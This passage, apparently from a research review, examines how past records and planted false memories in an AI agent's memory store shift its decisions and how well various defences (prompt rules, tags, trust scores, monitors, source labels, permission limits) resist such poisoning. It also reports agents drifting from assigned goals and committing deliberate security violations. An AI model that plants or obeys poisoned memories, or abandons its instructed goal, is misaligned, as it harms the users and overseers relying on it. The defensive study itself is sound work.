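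*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup much closer to a memory store. Models decided refund, warranty and claim requests under a written policy and were shown three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from denials to approvals made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approve 39 percentage points more requests. In a separate test with fictional policies, the effect was about the same size whether the cases appeared as a user message, the model's own message or a search result.

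When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing the stored decisions moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the reversed ones. The shift was 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. So a real search weakened the records' influence without removing it. Dabas and colleagues likewise found that memories of private habits changed agents' tool calls even when a memory system decided what to store and retrieve, and when only a small share of the retrieved memories were biased.

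Yao and colleagues reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points by telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. They had deliberately chosen borderline requests, which the criteria often didn't settle, so in many cases DeepSeek was using the records to decide what the criteria left open rather than overriding the criteria.

Yao and colleagues detected no tendency to follow the recorded decisions in the largest recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, although smaller models from the same companies did follow them. But the facts of the old cases still affected every Claude and GPT model tested. With the recorded decisions removed, old cases that clearly deserved approval lowered the models' approval rate for new requests by 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seems to have a weak claim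 compared with guests who had no water at all.

For some models, the instruction determines how much history affects their choices. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, showed 17 models a short record of harmful decisions and asked them to choose the next step. With a neutral instruction, leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never continued the harm, though some others often did. When the instruction also asked for consistency with the record, those leading models chose a harmful step more than 90% of the time. That instruction made consistency part of the stated goal, so the result doesn't show history overriding the goal. A firm that tells its invoice assistant to follow past practice would do something similar.

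### A changed goal or an unsold stock

Much of the inherited drift in the stock simulation looks like agents pursuing the correct goal badly. After the 32-quarter takeover, most models spent each new budget on the most profitable stocks but kept the clean stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. An agent might inherit $300 million in the wrong stocks and then put $10 million into the right ones every quarter. If prices don't change, its drift score after ten quarters is still 300/400, or 0.75, even though every purchase was correct.

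In one goal-switching run that it managed from the start, Qwen3 correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and named two old stocks it could sell. It then kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell, even though the system prompt required it to put its whole budget, including old investments, into stocks that suited the current phase. An agent that had adopted the emissions goal would have had no reason to spend its new money on profit. Clearer wording also helped in the pressure takeover, where GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't mention old investments but not when it did.

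*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* gives more direct evidence for the same reading. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 fairly small open models work through lists of requests, such as deleting old files. In the main comparison, one list included a file whose legal hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct, and a later file that was still on hold. After the first deletion, the most affected model avoided violations in 47% of runs, compared with 95% when the earlier file was an ordinary one. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models they asked judged the forbidden deletion to be allowed. Writing each file's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. These agents seem to have been trying to follow the rule but misjudging the case, though the prompt in the main tests left them to infer the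 rule.

An agent can also rely on outdated information even when it has the current information. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the relevant evidence in view and still failed 36 of 306 questions. Two AI judges attributed 16 of those failures to using an old value instead of the current one, though human reviewers tended to find fewer such cases. An agent can also depart from an earlier plan without abandoning the goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end of long programming jobs but was still working on what the user had asked for.

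Other results look more like a change of goal. After the pressure takeover, Qwen3 described the fund's commitment to sustainability approvingly, although it had been told to ignore emissions. A model that looked for explicitly planned security violations classified most of GPT-5 mini's as deliberate. But Qwen3 may have concluded from the record that the fund had changed its policy, and GPT-5 mini was moving towards a value it probably already had from training.

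Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run to state the goal they were "generally following". Agents that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal or a mixture of the right and wrong ones. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku recalled its instructions in detail and then said it was now seeking profit alone. These answers don't settle whether the agents' goals had changed, because the question invites an agent to describe its conduct, and an agent that had merely copied its past actions might answer the same way.

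A better test would keep the drifting history but turn the whole portfolio into cash, and tell the agent so. If an agent instructed to seek profit then bought profitable stocks, its earlier problem was with selling the stocks it held. If it bought low-emission stocks, the experimenter could ask it to state its current instructions, and then offer only companies that had never appeared in the history, so that it could not copy old purchases. If it correctly stated the profit goal but looked up the new companies' emissions and chose the cleanest, it would be pursuing low emissions against an instruction it understood.

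## Can goals be protected from the memory store?

A true record can do harm if an agent treats it as an instruction as well as information. For example, a firm's invoice assistant may retrieve an accurate record that the manager approved a 4% surcharge in March and take it as permission to pay one in June. Checking that records are true and come from people who would know is enough only if the agent uses them purely as information. Otherwise, the firm has to keep the assistant's goal where the memory store can't change it and enforce that goal in a way that doesn't depend on how the assistant reads its prompt.

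Records can influence an agent's behaviour as well as inform it. Dabas and colleagues found that stories about a user's private habits shifted a model's behaviour in the same direction as explicit instructions did. Defences can act when the agent writes a record, when the software retrieves it, or when the agent is about to use it.

### Before a record enters the store

The easiest defence to add is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to save requests it finds in documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this against attacks that plant false memories about the user. With a plain version of the line, Kimi-K2.6 still saved 86.6% of the false memories, compared with 95.0% without any defence. A version that software had refined through repeated testing cut this to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6%.

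They also had the software put tags around all outside text and remind the model not to form memories from that text. The table shows the share of false memories that each model saved.

| Model | No defence | Refined instruction | Refined instruction, adapted attack | Plain instruction and tags | Plain instruction and tags, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
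| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 22–25% | 68.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(Pulipaka and colleagues give two different figures for DeepSeek under the adapted attack.)

Tags protected Kimi well and DeepSeek badly, so a firm would have to test these defences on its own model and retest them after every update. With either version of the instruction, models still saved what users directly asked them to save. The researchers didn't measure what happens to true facts in documents. Halden's real change of address would also arrive by email, and an assistant that saves nothing from emails would have no record of it.

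All these defences look for text written to make the agent remember it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) instead tested conversations containing plain false statements, such as that the user has 15 playlists when the real number is 20. These made up only 1.2% of the store, but they cut an agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test let through all 360 false statements. A better filter probably wouldn't help much, because nothing in the wording shows that the number is wrong. The filter would need to have the right number already, in which case the agent wouldn't need the memory.

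### Choosing what comes back

Software can also rank records partly by where they came from. Karunanidhi's system adds a term for trust to a score much like the one Park and colleagues used in their simulated town. If similarity has weight w and an outside record loses a fixed penalty p, the outside record still ranks above a trusted one when

$$\text{sim}_{\text{outside}} - \text{sim}_{\text{trusted}} > \frac{p}{w}$$

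With the system's original settings, this margin was 0.175. The false statements gained about 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions. This exceeded the margin, so the trust term made no detectable difference. Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245 with a similarity weight of 0.45, which gives a margin of 0.54. In a store where most outside records were harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from outside, the software retrieved no records containing them for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many outside records can appear in the prompt, but has not built this.

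Al-Tawaha and colleagues left the ranking alone and trained a monitor to predict, from the request and the retrieved records, whether the reply would break a rule. It checks, for example, whether the records concern the same person as the request. In the medical practice it caught 97.0% of the violations (a recall of 0.970), and at the university registrar 98.4%. Its F1 scores, which combine recall R with precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, were only 0.692 and 0.573. Since

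$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

roughly 54% of the alarms were correct in the medical practice and 40% at the registrar.

In ordinary use, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct, because violations are rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases led to a violation, the monitor must have raised a false alarm on about 35% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, in an office where 1% of requests would lead to a violation, fewer than 3 alarms in 100 would be correct. After an alarm, the software can remove the suspect records, answer without memory, or send the request to a person to check. Doing any of these for a third of all requests would lose much of the benefit of having a memory.

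Filtering records by relevance has a similar problem. Dabas and colleagues used a small model to remove memories unrelated to the task, and it removed all the private habits that had distorted professional work. They then tested harder cases, in which a memory mattered only indirectly. For example, knowing that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics is useful for planning meals, because Singer argues against eating meat. In these 50 cases, the filter kept 61.0% of the useful memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

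### At the moment of use

The agent can also judge its own memories. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to decide whether each memory was relevant and ignore the ones that weren't. The share of important settings that it changed for the worse fell from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the memories were neutral. The instruction removed only about 40% of the harm above that neutral baseline. This isn't surprising, since the same model misapplies the memories and judges them.

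*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program that tries to find the particular record that would change the agent's behaviour. The paper uses "memory drift" for any misleading record that diverts an agent. The researchers tested the program on planted records, so their results are about poisoning more than gradual change.

DriftGuard learns from experiments done in advance. The researchers stop a run just before the agent acts, then continue it twice, once with the retrieved records unchanged and once after a language model has rewritten one record to remove anything that looks harmful while keeping the useful facts. They then check whether the rewriting changed the next action, stopped an attack or a rule violation, or turned a failed task into a success. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

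Doing this for every record while a user waits would be about 20 times slower than DriftGuard. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict the four results from what is known before the agent acts. A record's risk is the highest of the four predicted probabilities:

$$\text{risk} = \max(\hat{y}_{\text{action}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{attack}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{violation}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{task}})$$

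If the predictions for one record are 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, its risk is 0.06. In one set of tests the threshold was 0.033, so the software would rewrite this record before the agent used it.

DriftGuard caught 55% to 73% of the harmful records with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, when allowed to flag 10% of the harmless ones by mistake. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, caught 40% to 56%. On the hardest test, only about 4% of records were harmful, so 1,000 records would produce about 23 correct alarms and 96 false ones. False alarms matter less here than with a filter that deletes records, because a good rewrite keeps the useful content.

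On the test where dormant planted memories were most effective, DriftGuard cut their success rate from 77% to 3% and raised the agent's success at its real tasks from 12% to 56%. On two other tests, it cut the same attack's success rate from 23% to 6% and from 36% to 5%. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens to each task, while the next fastest defence added 6.2 seconds. The threshold has to be set correctly, though, because task success collapsed when DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything.

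Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one record at a time misses the combined effects of several. Suppose the invoice assistant retrieves two records of paying Halden without asking, and either would be enough to make it pay again. Rewriting only one doesn't change what the assistant does, because the other is still there, so each record looks harmless. This is most likely to happen in stores where one mistake has produced many similar records.

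### How people keep track of sources

People also have to judge where their memories came from. In 1993, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out a theory of this process, called source monitoring. They argued that a memory usually has no label giving its source, so people infer from its qualities whether they experienced something, imagined it or heard it from someone else. For example, memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and details of place than memories of imagined ones.

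These inferences can go wrong. In 1989, Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names and told them that nobody on it was famous. A day later, people were more likely to judge those names famous than names they had not seen, because the names felt familiar and they had forgotten why. The influence of a source's credibility can also fade faster than the message. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found in 1951 that an article at first persuaded readers less if they distrusted its source, but four weeks later the source made little difference.

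Asking where a memory came from can help prevent errors. In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then gave them a misleading description of it. When simply asked whether they had seen certain objects, people often said yes to objects that appeared only in the description. When they had to say where they had come across each object, the error disappeared.

### Records that carry their source

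A memory store could label each claim with its source, which human memory mostly fails to do, but many memory systems discard that label. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, prepared 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user made a claim, and in the other, the same claim came only from another source, such as a third party's report. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model saved some claims the user had never endorsed with more authority than their source justified. In the remaining combination, the model saved none of these claims. On average, models saved 26.0% of the unendorsed claims and gave about two thirds of those too much authority.

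When models had to save an unendorsed claim, they gave it false authority in 55.8% of cases. Telling them to record who had said it, how certain the speaker was and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 9.9%. In a full test, software that labelled each record with its authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that naming a source made much less difference. An agent that controlled access to a system had a false record that Alice was an administrator, and all five models tested wrongly granted about 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user ("a user states") substantially changed the result for only one model. But when the word "probably" was added to the claim, two models granted none of the requests and the others granted at most 40%. Explicitly marking records as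 unverified worked on some models and failed on others.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The words "a user states" identify a speaker but not what that speaker may authorise, whereas Zhan and colleagues' labels were about authority. Kwon's models were also older or smaller. Like people, models may need a prompt to consider the source before it affects their judgement.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) separated the effect of labeling records as untrusted from that of enforcing the label. Six models each worked as an office assistant in simulated runs of 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Some runs had no labels. In others, the model saw which records were untrusted, but nothing restricted how it used them. In the rest, the software also prevented untrusted records from starting an action and asked the user to confirm any payment detail that came from one.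 The last three columns show how often, when there was no attack, the assistant got a request right without involving the user.

| Model | Attack succeeds, no labels | Attack succeeds, labels shown | Attack succeeds, labels enforced | Right unaided, no labels | Right unaided, labels shown | Right unaided, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
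| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough to protect four of the models. But when Llama had only an untrusted record to use, it acted on that record in 347 of 349 cases, despite seeing the label. Enforcing the labels worked whether or not the model followed them. Some attacks on Llama still succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, 15% of attacks succeeded.

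The 86% comes from how Motwani designed the tasks. Of 105 requests, 15 were the first to depend on a particular genuine fact from outside, and for each of these the user had to answer one question or give one confirmation. The software then stored the answer as the user's own. When the software only showed labels, it merged the user's answers with untrusted records on the same subject, which made the merged record untrusted too. Careful models then prompted the user for the same detail again. A real user would probably find this annoying and might start approving requests without reading them.

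Labels also made it easier to clean up afterwards. When Motwani withdrew the documents that contained planted items, agents without labels still had 67% to 93% of the items they had saved, because nothing linked their notes to the documents. Agents with labels had none left. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that an agent's notes must inherit the low trust of their sources, since otherwise a web page rewritten in the agent's own words looks like its own knowledge. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) also records which retrieved entries influenced each new one. With such a record, a manager could trace the invoice assistant's entry "sent copy as usual" back to the stranger's email.

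Source labels are much less effective against ordinary drift. The manager approved all forty surcharges, so a label would correctly mark every approval as trustworthy. The assistant's mistake is to treat forty decisions about particular invoices as a rule, and checking facts or sources would not reveal that mistake.

### How certain the agent needs to be

A memory store that can correct an agent's plans can also mislead the agent. If the assistant's records could never change what it does, planted memories would be harmless, but the warning about the fraudster would also be useless. Lam and colleagues describe this tradeoff as a conflict between stability and plasticity.

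How much the assistant should rely on a record depends on what it is about to do. Suppose following a record gains B if the record is right and loses L if it is wrong. Following it is worthwhile only if the chance p that it is right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

Say an email gives a new bank account for Halden. If the account is genuine, using it avoids a €50 late fee, and if it isn't, the firm loses €5,000. The assistant should pay only if it is more than 99% sure the account is genuine. If it is only preparing a draft for the manager to check, a mistake wastes a few minutes, so it can use a much less certain record. Motwani's rules work this way, since an untrusted record could fill in a draft without confirmation but could not start a payment. Deleting the record when it arrives would protect the payment, but the assistant could no longer use the record in the draft.

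A second source can make the agent more certain. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory as well as the false record about Alice, they made the right decision every time. Without the directory, telling models to distrust their memory made them pass every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

Some defences barely affect accuracy or token use, but this may be because they do very little. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four of them on ordinary conversations with no attacker and found no detectable loss of accuracy. All four together used only 4.5% more tokens. But two never intervened, and a third dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged. A check of 50 dropped memories found a good reason in the content for only two.

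### What developers leave to users

According to OpenAI's help pages from 2025, ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or start a temporary chat that neither uses nor creates memories. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so a memory planted by a malicious document may remain after the user deletes the chat about that document. Pulipaka and colleagues say that ChatGPT places every saved memory in the prompt, so there is no retrieval step where memories could be filtered.

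Developers of agents that take actions rely more on limits outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's instruction files and notes are not enforced settings. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, users have to set permission rules or write a script that runs before the action and can stop it. OpenClaw's security documentation likewise describes rules in the prompt as soft guidance, with firm limits coming from tool permissions, approvals and isolation from the rest of the computer. The person running OpenClaw can turn these limits off.

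With limits like these, the firm could require the manager's approval for every invoice above its purchase order, whatever the assistant remembers. But it can't write a similar rule for paying only valid invoices, because deciding whether an invoice is valid takes judgment. The firm could give that decision to a second model that sees the original instruction and the invoice but not the store. Forty old approvals couldn't influence this model, but it would also have no record of why the manager approved the surcharge in March, so it would probably question every Halden invoice that included one.
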